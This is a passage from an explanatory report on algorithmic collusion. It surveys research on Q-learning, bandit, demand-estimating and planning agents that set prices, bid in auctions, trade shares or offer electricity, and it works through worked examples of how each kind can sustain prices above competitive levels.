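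Differences in training explain part of the gap. Unlike the original sellers, all 1,024 pairs trained for two million periods whether or not their policies had settled, and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule. The one-period cut lost money in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4% on average. Ten sellers are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but it evidently does not disappear with longer training.

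Enforced collusion requires a threat that deters even the most profitable deviation, and nearly all these pairs lack one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the sellers never try the deviations that would be profitable. However, the 17.5% is what a seller could gain against a rival that never changes its policy. A rival that kept learning might eliminate that gain, so the figure is better read as a measure of the error in the learned policies than as a forecast of what a better program would earn.

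Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers can get stuck in this way. In their model, sellers start with every table entry at zero, explore for a limited time and then always choose the price that looks best. With positive probability, they all charge the same high price throughout exploration and then keep charging it, because they have never discovered that undercutting is more profitable. They can also get stuck at the competitive price in the same way, so chance decides where they end up. Chica and colleagues also identify tables that would make the sellers follow grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if they are patient enough, so their theory allows for both explanations of high prices.

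### Longer price lists

If coordination depends on a well-trained path through the table, a larger table should make coordination harder. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept training at two million periods and enlarged the table by increasing the number of possible prices. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. At 100 and 200 prices, almost every pair ended at the same level.

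That level has a simple explanation that involves no coordination. *Artificial Collusion* calculates that the best price against a rival that picks its prices at random, as both sellers do early in training, is about 1.58, whatever happened in the previous period. This corresponds to a price index of 0.24. With 100 prices the table has a million entries, and with 200 it has eight million, far too many to learn well in two million periods. The sellers seem to have learned little beyond how to price against a random rival.

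The experiment is therefore better evidence about short training than about long price lists. Calvano and colleagues ran their sessions until the policies settled and reported a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices. A price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit index of only about 0.37.

### The evidence for learned punishment

Calvano and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on the forced price cut. In their 2023 paper, they call collusion genuine if a reward–punishment scheme sustains it, and spurious if the sellers are missing a chance to earn more. To tell the two apart, they again removed the memory or patience that punishment needs.

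This time the market had two sellers of identical products that cost 1 to supply and that customers would buy at any price up to 2. When the sellers explored at random, as in the 2020 experiment, and had no memory, prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Sellers that had memory but put little weight on future profits also priced competitively. Profits rose above 80% of the monopoly level only when sellers had memory and put a lot of weight on future profits.

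The results changed when the researchers replaced random exploration with optimistic initial values. These start every table entry too high, so a seller keeps trying each price until the profits it earns bring that price's entry down. Prices then stayed high even without memory or patience. Calvano and colleagues classify these high prices as spurious and those from patient sellers with random exploration as potentially genuine.

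This is the strongest evidence on their side. If high prices came only from poor learning, it is not obvious why they would appear specifically when future profits matter to the sellers and they can react to each other. But it shows only that the prospect of future losses influences what the programs learn, not that the finished policies deter every profitable deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the sellers' responses deter a simple one-period price cut but call the deterrence incomplete.

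*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that two Q-learners that begin by always defecting can learn a real punishment scheme called win-stay, lose-shift. In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, though both would be better off if both cooperated. The two-price market has this structure, with the high price as cooperation.

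The two-price market illustrates how the proof works. With δ at 0.95, charging the low price forever is worth about 4.46 to each seller if both do it, and charging the high price forever is worth 6.75. Suppose both sellers begin by charging the low price in every state. Each seller's table entry for the low price after a low-price period then falls towards 4.46. If the untried entry for the high price in that state starts at 5, the low-price entry eventually drops below it and both sellers switch to the high price.

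The sellers still charge the low price after a high-price period, so they now alternate between the two prices. The entry for going back to the low price falls towards 5.57, the value of alternating. If the entry for staying at the high price starts at 6, both sellers eventually stay at the high price, and that entry then rises towards 6.75.

The proof depends on these optimistic starting values and on both learners sharing a single table. Without exploration, the sellers therefore always charge the same price, so neither ever undercuts the other. The table entries that make them respond to an undercut with a low price are left over from the initial policy of always charging the low price. The result is an equilibrium in which undercutting is unprofitable, but the sellers didn't learn the punishment from experience. When the sellers explore a little, Bertrand and colleagues prove only that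 the learners will probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy that precedes it.

Simulations suggest that learners with separate tables can find the same rule. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning sellers in a simplified market used win-stay, lose-shift. In 1,000 runs of the two-price market, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel found that 41% of pairs settled on win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% on grim trigger. Another 3.6% always charged the low price, and about 53% ended in no equilibrium. Yet both sellers were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices came from pairs without a working punishment scheme. Researchers cannot repeat this count for the original market, because with 15 prices the number of possible pairs of policies has 530 digits.

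## High prices from learners that make no threats

In Waltman and Kaymak's *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), sellers restricted output more when they had no memory and no concern for future profit. Sellers without memory cannot punish a rival, so the learning itself must have held output down. Waltman and Kaymak presented Q-learning as one of the few learning models that could explain collusion where sellers can neither punish nor communicate.

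### Estimates that rise and fall together

Banchio and Mantegazza worked out one such mechanism in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. To illustrate it, the table gives a seller's profit per round in an invented market with two prices.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 10 | 3 |
| Seller charges low | 12 | 5 |

The low price earns 2 more than the high price whatever the rival charges, so under competition both sellers charge the low price and earn 5 each. Suppose two Q-learning sellers, A and B, have no memory of past prices and aim only for current profit. Each then needs only two estimates, one of the profit from each price. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it charged a tenth of the way towards the profit it earned and leaves the other unchanged.

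| Round | Prices (A, B) | Profits (A, B) | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 9.60, 9.50 | 9.60, 9.40 |
| 1 | Low, high | 12, 3 | 9.60, 9.75 | 8.94, 9.40 |
| 2 | Low, low | 5, 5 | 9.60, 9.28 | 8.94, 8.96 |
| 3 | High, low | 3, 12 | 8.94, 9.28 | 8.94, 9.26 |
| 4 | Low, low | 5, 5 | 8.94, 8.85 | 8.94, 8.84 |
| 5 | High, high | 10, 10 | 9.05, 8.85 | 9.05, 8.84 |
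| 15 | High, high | 10, 10 | 9.67, 8.85 | 9.67, 8.84 |

In round 1, A tries the low price at random and earns 12, so it prefers the low price. B earns only 3 at the high price, and its estimate for that price drops until it prefers the low price too. In round 2 both earn 5, which lowers their estimates for the low price. A's estimate for the high price is still 9.60, because A hasn't charged it since the start. A therefore returns to the high price before B does and earns 3, and its estimate for that price falls to the same level as B's. After one more round at the low price, both sellers prefer the high price at the same time. Their estimates for it then rise together until a few more lucky experiments with the low price restart the cycle.

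The sellers never learn that the low price is better because they compare profits earned against different rival prices. Each seller mostly charges the same price as its rival, so it compares roughly 10, when both prices are high, with 5, when both are low. The useful comparisons are 10 with 12 when the rival's price is high, and 3 with 5 when it is low. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The sellers experiment independently, but their estimates become linked because each seller's profit depends on both prices.

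To find out when such cycles can last, Banchio and Mantegazza treated the updates as very small and very frequent, which turns the random process into a smooth one that differential equations can describe. They proved that, for sellers that start with identical estimates, lasting high prices are possible only if the share of random choices is below

1 − √(gain from undercutting ÷ loss to the undercut rival)

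In the invented market the gain is 2 and the loss is 7, so the limit is about 47%. Researchers usually let Q-learning sellers choose at random 10% of the time or less. At 10%, Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas imply that both sellers would prefer the high price about 98% of the time, if their early estimates for it were favourable enough. If the sellers start with different estimates, their prices become chaotic, but simulations gave similar averages.

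An average price would conceal these cycles. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) argues more generally that average long-run outcomes are not enough to describe how learning sellers behave. Banchio and Mantegazza count coupling as collusion because an observer couldn't distinguish it from Green and Porter's cartel, in which occasional price wars interrupt long stretches of high prices. But B charges the low price in round 2 because its estimate for the high price has fallen. It has no record of what A did, so it isn't penalising A, and no threat enforces the high prices.

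### Updating the prices nobody charged

Coupling depends on each seller updating only its estimate for the price it charged. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) calls this asynchronous learning and compares it with synchronous learning, in which a seller also works out what its other prices would have earned in the same round and updates its estimates for them.

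In the invented market, this change ends the high prices at once. The low price would always have earned 2 more than the high price, so each update moves the gap between the two estimates a tenth of the way towards 2. A's estimate for the low price starts 0.10 below its estimate for the high price, and after one full update it is 0.11 above. B's goes from 0.20 below to 0.02 above. Both switch to the low price, and because the gap keeps growing, they return to the high price only when they pick at random.

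Asker and colleagues found the same contrast in a larger market. Two sellers offered identical goods that cost 2 to supply. Each chose among 100 prices up to 10, and the cheaper seller served all customers. When the sellers ignored future profit, synchronous updating led to competitive prices, while asynchronous updating could lead to prices close to the monopoly level. Banchio and Mantegazza later proved that sellers in this market can settle only at 2.03 or 2.13 if all their estimates adjust at the same speed and they experiment only a little. Both prices are competitive, and there are two only because sellers can't choose prices between those on the list.

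A seller needs more information to learn this way, because it has to know how much it would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The calculation also holds the rival's price fixed, so it leaves out any retaliation, just as regret does. That is fine if the rival doesn't retaliate, but it would mislead a seller facing a real punishment scheme.

### Experiments that fall into step

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied sellers that set prices as if they had no competitors. Each used an algorithm called upper confidence bound, or UCB, which gives every price a score:

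average profit from the price + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The second term is a bonus for prices the seller has rarely tried. The seller always charges the price with the highest score, and an untried price has an infinite score. If demand is stable and the seller really is a monopolist, this rule will find the best price.

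Two such sellers can start charging the same price almost immediately. Suppose that in the invented market A starts with the high price and B with the low one, so they earn 3 and 12. Each then tries its other price, and they earn 12 and 3. Both sellers have now earned 3 from the high price and 12 from the low one. Their rule is random only when it breaks ties, so they charge the same price in every later round, earning 10 each at the high price or 5 each at the low one. Their average earnings from each price move towards those figures, and both sellers settle on the high price.

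Random variation in sales can break this synchrony, and Hansen, Misra and Pai tested how much variation that takes. In their simulations, a seller that charged p while its rival charged r sold 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units and had no costs. The competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price 0.80. The sellers chose among 91 prices for 2 million periods, and the results come from the last 1,000. Sellers ended up near the competitive price when random noise was much larger than the differences in profit between prices, and at prices statistically indistinguishable from the monopoly price when there was little noise. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of the high-noise simulations and 69% of the low-noise ones.

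Under the demand formula, the price that looks best to a seller depends on whether its rival's price moves with its own. If the rival stays at 0.40, the seller sells 0.72 − 0.9p units, and its best price is 0.40. If the rival always matches its price, it sells 0.48 − 0.3p units, and its best price seems to be 0.80. Customers then look a third as sensitive to price as they really are, because the rival's price rises whenever the seller's does.

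Two further simulations are good evidence that this correlation causes the high prices. When the sellers instead experimented at random 1% of the time, prices were competitive at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other copied its price in real time, prices reached the monopoly level at every noise level, including those that had produced competitive prices before.

It is less clear how often this would happen in practice, since it requires matching algorithms and fairly predictable sales. The test also ran for 2 million periods. Hansen, Misra and Pai suggest that a period could last 15 minutes, which would make the test 57 years long, although prices may have risen long before the end.

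### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

A firm can also price by fitting a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, then charging the most profitable price on that curve. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, argue that this is closer to what many firms do than Q-learning is. In their model, every seller leaves its rivals' prices out of the curve. The sellers first set prices independently at random, a phase that could represent the years before they bought the software. They then refit the curve and reprice in every period.

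In another invented market with two sellers, each sells 100 units, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. Goods cost nothing to supply, so the competitive price is about 67 and the monopoly price is 100. If both sellers' early prices vary independently around 80, each correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 loses one sale and that its best price is 70, so both cut to 70.

That shared cut distorts the next estimates. Each seller sold 60 units at a price of 80 and now sells 65 units at a price of 70. If its rival had stayed at 80, it would have sold 70 units. Each seller therefore estimates that the cut wins 5 extra units, when cutting alone would have won 10. This makes the fitted curve less steep and raises the recommended price. Both sellers make the same mistake at the same time, which keeps their prices correlated.

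Baek and colleagues prove that this correlation need not fade. If all sellers start from the same average price, experiment only slightly and continue for long enough, the outcome depends on where they began:

| Average starting price | Final price |
|---|---|
| Below the competitive price | Monopoly price |
| Between the competitive and monopoly prices | The starting price |
| Above the monopoly price | Monopoly price |

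The sellers in the example would drift back up to 80. They would stop there because further periods at the historical average add nothing to the correlation. A market that starts with somewhat high prices keeps them, and one that starts with prices below the competitive level ends up at the monopoly price.

Prices end up above the competitive level even if the sellers' starting averages aren't identical, as long as they are fairly similar and on the same side of that level. With two sellers, more than a quarter of all possible combinations of starting averages meet this condition.

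Baek and colleagues also simulated a market based on estimates of rental demand in Greater Boston, with different kinds of apartments and tenants. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level for a broad range of starting conditions. This supports the mechanism but isn't evidence that Boston rents are too high, because the researchers set costs so that the observed rents would be the competitive ones.

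The result depends on sellers experimenting only at the start. Baek and colleagues describe two other recent papers, one by Light and Wang and one by Yang and colleagues, in which sellers keep making small independent changes to their prices. Those sellers reach the competitive price unless they coordinate their experiments or imitate each other's prices. Because the changes are independent and continue over time, each seller can see how customers respond when only its own price changes.

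### A learner facing an optimiser

In all these cases, at least one seller has misunderstood its market. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can be high even when neither seller could earn noticeably more by changing its algorithm.

Their main model has two sellers of identical goods that cost nothing to supply. Customers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1, and the seller with the lower price makes the sale. The competitive price is close to zero. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, chooses the pricing policy that earns it the most against that algorithm.

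If the optimiser always charged 1, the learner would charge slightly less and make every sale. The optimiser does better by drawing its price at random from the same distribution in every round. The learner then has to choose between selling often at a low price and selling rarely at a high one.

The best distribution is easy to work out if prices can take any value. For each price p between about 0.37 and 1, the optimiser charges more than p with probability 0.37/p. A learner that charges p then earns an average of p × 0.37/p = 0.37 per round, whichever price in that range it picks. With a slight adjustment, the optimiser can make a price just below 1 the most profitable for the learner, so the learner charges that price. The learner then makes the sale in about 37% of rounds, when the optimiser charges 1. In the other 63%, the optimiser makes the sale at an average price of about 0.58.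 Each seller earns about 0.37 per round, and customers pay 0.74 on average.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this average price numerically, for lists of up to 200 prices. They also proved a broader but weaker result. If the optimiser earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random, both sellers earn at least a fixed share of monopoly revenue, however fine the price list. The share in the proof is small, about 1% for the optimiser.

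Neither seller wants to switch policies. The optimiser's prices don't depend on what the learner does, so the learner can do no better than find the best price against them, which a no-regret algorithm does. If the optimiser cut its price for good, the learner would adapt by undercutting it, and both would earn less. To show that no cleverer policy would help the optimiser either, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues need the stronger assumption that the learner has no swap regret, meaning that it couldn't have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with another.

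In the model, total demand is fixed and the sellers compete for long enough to make the cost of learning negligible. The goods must be identical, or customers must at least react strongly to small price differences. The learner also observes its rival's prices and can calculate what every other price would have earned. Such calculations restored competition between the sellers in Asker and colleagues' study, but they don't here because only one of the two sellers learns this way.

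Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases. Hartline (2026) disagrees in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepting that the outcome isn't competitive but arguing that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit. In Hartline's view, the learner responds as well as it can to the demand it faces, which is a basic expectation of any good pricing algorithm. Only the optimiser behaves non-competitively, by planning around how its rival will learn.

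Hartline's distinction matters for deciding who is responsible. The learner's response makes lower prices unprofitable for the optimiser, but the learner undercuts only because that has become its best reply. Nothing deters the learner from cutting its own price. The case is therefore closer to an advantage in commitment than to a cartel, although customers still pay about three-quarters of the monopoly price.

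### Which learners compete

Many learning algorithms do reach the competitive price when they face each other. Bichler and colleagues proved that sellers end up at the competitive price or right next to it when they all use mean-based algorithms. These algorithms almost never charge a price whose average profit so far is clearly lower than another's. The proof covers the logit market, a market with linear demand, and one in which the cheapest seller serves everyone.

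The argument works by elimination. When the cheapest seller serves everyone, the highest price is always a poor choice, so the sellers gradually stop charging it. The next highest price then becomes a poor choice, and so on down to the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved a similar result, but the number of rounds in their guarantee grows so fast with the number of prices that it exceeds 10^78 with only 20 prices. The proof therefore shows where prices end up but gives no useful estimate of how long they take to get there.

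Bichler and colleagues simulated four common algorithms in five markets, with 21 possible prices and 250,000 rounds. When all sellers used the same algorithm, prices stayed well above the competitive level only with UCB, and even then the results varied a lot between runs. When two sellers used different algorithms, prices ended at or near the competitive level. High prices among UCB sellers became much less common with more than three sellers.

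The main difference between learners that compete and learners that keep prices high is whether they compare prices under the same conditions. Mean-based algorithms, which compete, judge every price over the same history. Some of them, such as Exp3, observe only the profit from the price they charged, but compensate by giving more weight to results from prices they rarely charge. Coupled Q-learners and synchronised UCB sellers, which keep prices high, compare profits from rounds in which their rival behaved differently.

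This may also explain why two studies of sellers that experimented at random seem to contradict each other. Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers became coupled, while those simulated by Hansen, Misra and Pai competed. Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers moved every estimate by the same fraction, so the estimate for a rarely charged price changed slowly. Hansen, Misra and Pai's sellers averaged all past results for each price, so one new result could greatly change the estimate for a price they had seldom tried.

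Two no-regret learners can still settle into a pattern with prices above the competitive level if the cheapest seller serves everyone. Bichler and colleagues calculated an example of such a pattern, but in their example with linear demand they found only patterns close to the competitive price. In their 2025 overview, they wrote that no comprehensive theory yet explains when learning algorithms reach equilibrium.

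A flawed learning algorithm can survive in the market even if its owner knows about the flaw. In the first invented market, if one of the two coupled sellers switched to updating all its estimates, it would earn 12 for a short time. Its rival would then adjust, and both would earn 5, about half of what they had earned before. Hansen, Misra and Pai similarly suggest that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified".

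## Agents that bid in auctions, financial markets and electricity markets

In most of the simulations so far, sellers posted prices and customers responded to them directly. In an auction, a share market or a power market, agents submit bids or orders, and an auctioneer, market maker or grid operator uses these to set a price. Participants often can't see what their rivals submitted, so they can punish a deviation only after inferring it from the outcome.

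### Bidders that learn to bid low

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, while in a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid. A cartel of bidders keeps its bids low, so the seller loses revenue. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) reports that Banchio and Skrzypacz found in 2022 that Q-learning bidders depressed bids more in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions.

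The payment rules may explain this. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1 and can bid any multiple of 0.1 from 0.1 to 1, with ties settled at random. If both bid 0.1, each wins half the time and earns 0.45 on average. In a first-price auction, a bidder that switches to 0.2 while its rival stays at 0.1 earns 0.8, but one that switches to 0.6 earns only 0.4. Four of the nine higher bids earn more than 0.45. In a second-price auction, all nine earn 0.9, because the winner pays its rival's bid of 0.1. Random experiments are therefore more likely to break up low bidding in second-price auctions.

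The first-price rule also helps bids come back down. If a bidder is bidding 0.8 and its rival drops to 0.2, the bidder earns 0.2 but could earn 0.7 by bidding 0.3, so it has a reason to lower its bid too. In a second-price auction, it would earn 0.8 with either bid. First-price bidders can therefore drift back to low bids together, much as coupled Q-learning sellers drift back to high prices.

This explanation involves no threat. Bidders that could agree on a winner, such as through a chat channel, would find a cartel easier to enforce in a second-price auction. The agreed winner would bid 1 and the other bidder 0.1. The winner would pay 0.1, and the loser couldn't profit by outbidding it, because it would have to pay at least 1. If Q-learning bidders depress bids more in the format where a cartel is harder to enforce, the cause is probably how they learn.

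Rawat tested whether the difference between auction formats holds for other bidding software, in six experiments with hundreds of trials and up to 100,000 auctions per trial. Some bidders used contextual bandits, which estimate the profit from each bid given the available information. Others used budget pacing, which adjusts bids to spread a fixed budget over many auctions. Rawat says budget pacing dominates on the major advertising platforms.

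| Bidding software | Revenue gain from more bidders, relative to average revenue | Format with higher revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 11% | Almost no difference |
| Q-learning, values that depend on other bidders' information | 12% | Second-price, slightly |
| Contextual bandit, LinUCB | 29% | Second-price |
| Contextual bandit, Thompson sampling | Smaller, but still the strongest factor | Second-price |
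| Budget pacing, dual-variable method | 27% | First-price |
| Budget pacing, feedback controller | 18% | First-price |

The first row qualifies Banchio and Skrzypacz's finding even for Q-learning. But Rawat's figures are averages over many settings, which could dilute an effect that appears only in some of them. The last two rows matter more in practice, because an advertising platform that switched to second-price auctions to counter low bids would lose revenue if its bidders were pacing their budgets.

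Rawat uses the term "bid suppression" rather than "collusion" because the experiments don't test for punishment. The seller can face the same shortfall whether a bidder explores too little, saves its budget or punishes rivals.

### The Kyle model of share trading

Economists often study trading on private information with a model that Kyle published in 1985. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a version with several informed traders. Each period has five steps:

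1. The informed traders learn an asset's value v, measured as the difference from what everyone expected.
2. Each informed trader submits an order of β × v. The intensity β measures how aggressively it trades on what it knows.
3. Noise traders, who trade for unrelated reasons such as needing cash, submit a random order u.
4. A market maker sees only the total order y and sets the price p = λ × y. The price impact λ is positive because heavy buying suggests good news.
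5. Each informed trader earns (v − p) times its order.

A larger order earns more per unit of mispricing but moves the price against the trader. With two informed traders, the first earns on average

v² × β₁ × [1 − λ(β₁ + β₂)]

Trader 1's best response is β₁ = (1 − λβ₂)/(2λ). If both traders respond this way, each trades with intensity β = 1/(3λ). The market maker sets λ so that the price is its best estimate of v. If v and u both have a standard deviation of 1, this requires λ = 2β/(4β² + 1). Solving the two equations gives β = 0.71 and λ = 0.47. At this λ, a cartel maximising the traders' joint profit would choose a combined intensity of 1/(2λ), or 0.53 each.

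| Situation | Own intensity | Rival's intensity | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Cartel | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Best one-period deviation from the cartel | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

This is the two-seller Cournot market with orders in place of output. The cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit in both markets. The price is also less informative under a cartel, reflecting on average only half of v, compared with two-thirds under competition.

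These figures apply when price impact is fixed at its competitive value, as it is in Tran and Yu's main runs with language-model traders. If the market maker adjusted to the cartel, each member would trade with intensity 0.50 and earn only about 6% more than under competition.

### When a price can reveal a deviation

A trader in this market doesn't see its rival's order. Suppose v is 1 and one cartel member raises its intensity from 0.53 to 0.80. The total order grows by 0.27, which is small compared with the noise traders' order, whose standard deviation is 1. The other member can't tell from the price whether its partner deviated or the noise traders happened to buy.

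Less noise wouldn't make a deviation easier to spot, because the market maker would respond more strongly to each order and the informed traders would shrink their orders in proportion.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) adds investors who ignore news about the asset, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. The market maker also dislikes holding inventory. In the paper's main market, these changes keep price impact at about 1/500, almost regardless of how the informed traders behave.

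When v is one standard deviation above average, the cartel order there is 125 per trader, the competitive order is 167, and the best deviation from the cartel is 188. A deviation therefore adds about 63 to the total order. If the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 0.1, the other traders can detect the deviation from the price at once. If the standard deviation is 100, the deviation is hard to distinguish from noise trading. Dou and colleagues prove that a trigger strategy can sustain a cartel only if noise is low enough and investors who ignore news trade enough.

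### Two routes to cartel-like profits

Dou and colleagues then replaced the informed traders with two Q-learning agents. Each agent observed the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, then chose among 15 orders, so its Q-table had 46,500 entries. The market maker also learned, estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions at each noise level, and each session ended once neither trader's policy had changed for a million periods.

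With low noise, the average profit index was about 0.75, so the traders earned about 10% more than under competition. To see what sustained these profits, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order to the noise traders' total, which moved the price against the informed traders. A shock of about 0.25% of an informed trader's usual order had no effect on later trading. Shocks of about 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker response in the one after.

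That pattern suggests a trigger price, as in Green and Porter's model of a cartel. When the researchers hid the previous price from the traders, the profit index fell to zero.

Dou and colleagues explain how trial and error could lead two traders to trade cautiously. Aggressive orders look best early on, when rivals trade at random. Once both traders are aggressive, profits fall, and they learn from occasional experiments that cautious orders earn more after periods in which the price moved only moderately. Cautious trading keeps price movements moderate, so the traders return to the same states and the habit is reinforced. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still looks best, which serves as the punishment for abandoning caution.

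As noise increased, the profit index first fell and then rose again. In noisy markets the traders had learned to be cautious for a different reason, which is that luck affects the profit from larger orders more. With a noise level of 100, a typical swing in the noise traders' order changes the profit from the competitive order of 167 by about 33, when the average profit is only 56. The same swing changes the profit from the cartel order of 125 by about 25.

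Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck. If an aggressive order loses money, its table entry drops and the trader stops using it, so later results can't correct the entry. If the order does unusually well, the trader keeps using it until average results bring the entry back down. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity". Dou says in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) that the agents "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal".

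Changes in the market affect the two routes differently, which is good evidence that they are distinct. More noise reduces profit when traders rely on a price trigger but raises it when they abandon aggressive orders. Traders' patience matters when they use a trigger but has little effect when they abandon aggressive orders. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues also found that traders who use a trigger take their extra profit mainly from investors who ignore news, while those who abandon aggressive orders take it mainly from noise traders.

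Only the low-noise case could be enforced collusion, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Dou and colleagues report that the learned policies are approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no agent would profit from a small change to its policy. That result does not cover larger changes, like those that were profitable in the pricing duopoly.

Tran and Yu ran a more direct test on Q-learning traders. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to make its most profitable one-period deviation, and kept all the random draws the same. In their main run, the traders had closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel intensity, but the rival didn't react to the deviation, which was profitable. Traders that maximized only current profit were even more cautious, and the effect disappeared when traders also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't placed. This supports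 the over-pruning explanation. With low noise, the rival did respond more aggressively, so those traders may have learned to react to deviations, but the deviation was still profitable.

Dou and colleagues call both routes "collusion". Their definition requires only that traders earn more than under competition and that each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues rule out in their abstract. Taken literally, Brown's definition would exclude all tacit collusion. The objection is stronger against the high-noise case, where the traders don't respond to each other.

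It is also unclear how such traders would learn in practice. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, and at one trade per second, even 20 million periods would take 231 days of nonstop trading. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train their software in simulated markets first. But Q-learning sellers lost most of their extra profit when they were paired with sellers they had not trained with.

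### Traders that plan ahead

The same researchers have since studied traders that anticipate how their orders will change the market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) calls the earlier agents "reactive" because they only update their estimates after seeing results. Agents with a planning module can learn a scheme whose payoff comes several steps later.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market where AI planning agents trade alongside investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When there was enough of this trend-following, the agents learned to trade aggressively in the same direction, push the price away from the asset's value, and then unwind their positions together. They did this without communicating, and made money at the expense of the trend-followers.

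This behaviour differs from that of the cartels above, whose members trade less than competitors would, and it is harder to sustain. Once a large bubble has formed, each trader has an incentive to abandon the joint plan. If a deviation prevents a large bubble from forming, the other traders can do little to punish it. Dou reports that the agents overcame both problems with a more complex set of price triggers. Goldstein considers this behaviour potentially more damaging than the earlier kind because it makes prices volatile as well as less informative.

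### Generators on a constrained grid

In many electricity markets, each generator submits the prices at which it will supply power. The grid operator then chooses the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any line. The price at each location is the cost of supplying one more unit there. If a line is full, no more cheap power can get through, and a generator near the customers can charge more.

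*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generators on a network with seven locations. The 18 simulated markets covered every combination of three levels of demand and three levels of cost difference between generators, with and without line limits. The agents used neural networks and trained for 100,000 rounds. Each controlled only how steeply its offer price rose above its true cost as it supplied more power.

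Their benchmark is the outcome when every generator bids its true cost. This is stricter than the competitive (Nash) price used elsewhere in this report. A generator behind a full transmission line can profitably bid above cost without any help from its rivals, so a markup over this benchmark may come from ordinary market power, collusion or both.

Markups were modest without line limits and much higher with them. Total capacity was 157 megawatts and demand never exceeded 96, so without line limits any three of the four generators could always meet demand. With limits, some locations depended on particular generators.

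Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three of the markets with line limits for closer study and applied three tests:

| Test | Low demand, large cost differences | Low demand, medium cost differences | Medium demand, large cost differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force one generator to maximise its current profit, and see whether rivals cut their bids and later restore them | Yes | Yes, but only two of three rivals | No |
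| Retrain with little memory or patience, and see whether bids fall | Not consistently, but the punishment disappears | Not consistently, but the punishment disappears | No clear change |
| Let generators take turns choosing best responses, and see whether profits rise at first and then fall below the learned level | Broadly yes | Yes | No |

They classify the first two markets as consistent with tacit collusion and the third as ordinary market power. All three had prices above the benchmark, so under this classification high prices alone are not enough to identify tacit collusion.

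The evidence for enforced collusion is weaker than that classification suggests. In the second test, bids stayed at similar levels when generators couldn't punish or didn't value the future, although prices were expected to fall. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute this partly to the line limits. High prices therefore didn't depend on punishment, even though the generators had learned to punish.

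The third test partly repeats a selection criterion, since Seredyński and Tsaousoglou favoured markets where a generator could gain by deviating in the short run. In the first test, they report that rivals' responses made the deviation less profitable, but not necessarily unprofitable. They tested only three markets, chosen because they looked suspicious, so the results don't show how common such behaviour would be. They call the results an alarm bell and say they aren't conclusive.

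### What agents see and whom they can punish

How easily agents can punish a deviation depends partly on the trace it leaves:

| Market | What an agent observes | How a rival's deviation appears |
|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | The rival's exact last price | Directly |
| Sealed-bid auction | Whether it won, what it paid, and anything the auctioneer discloses | As a lost auction or a higher payment |
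| Share trading | The last price and the asset's true value | As an unusual price, which noise traders could also have caused |
| Simulated electricity market | Its own output and profit, and the price at every location | As a change in prices, with no rival named |

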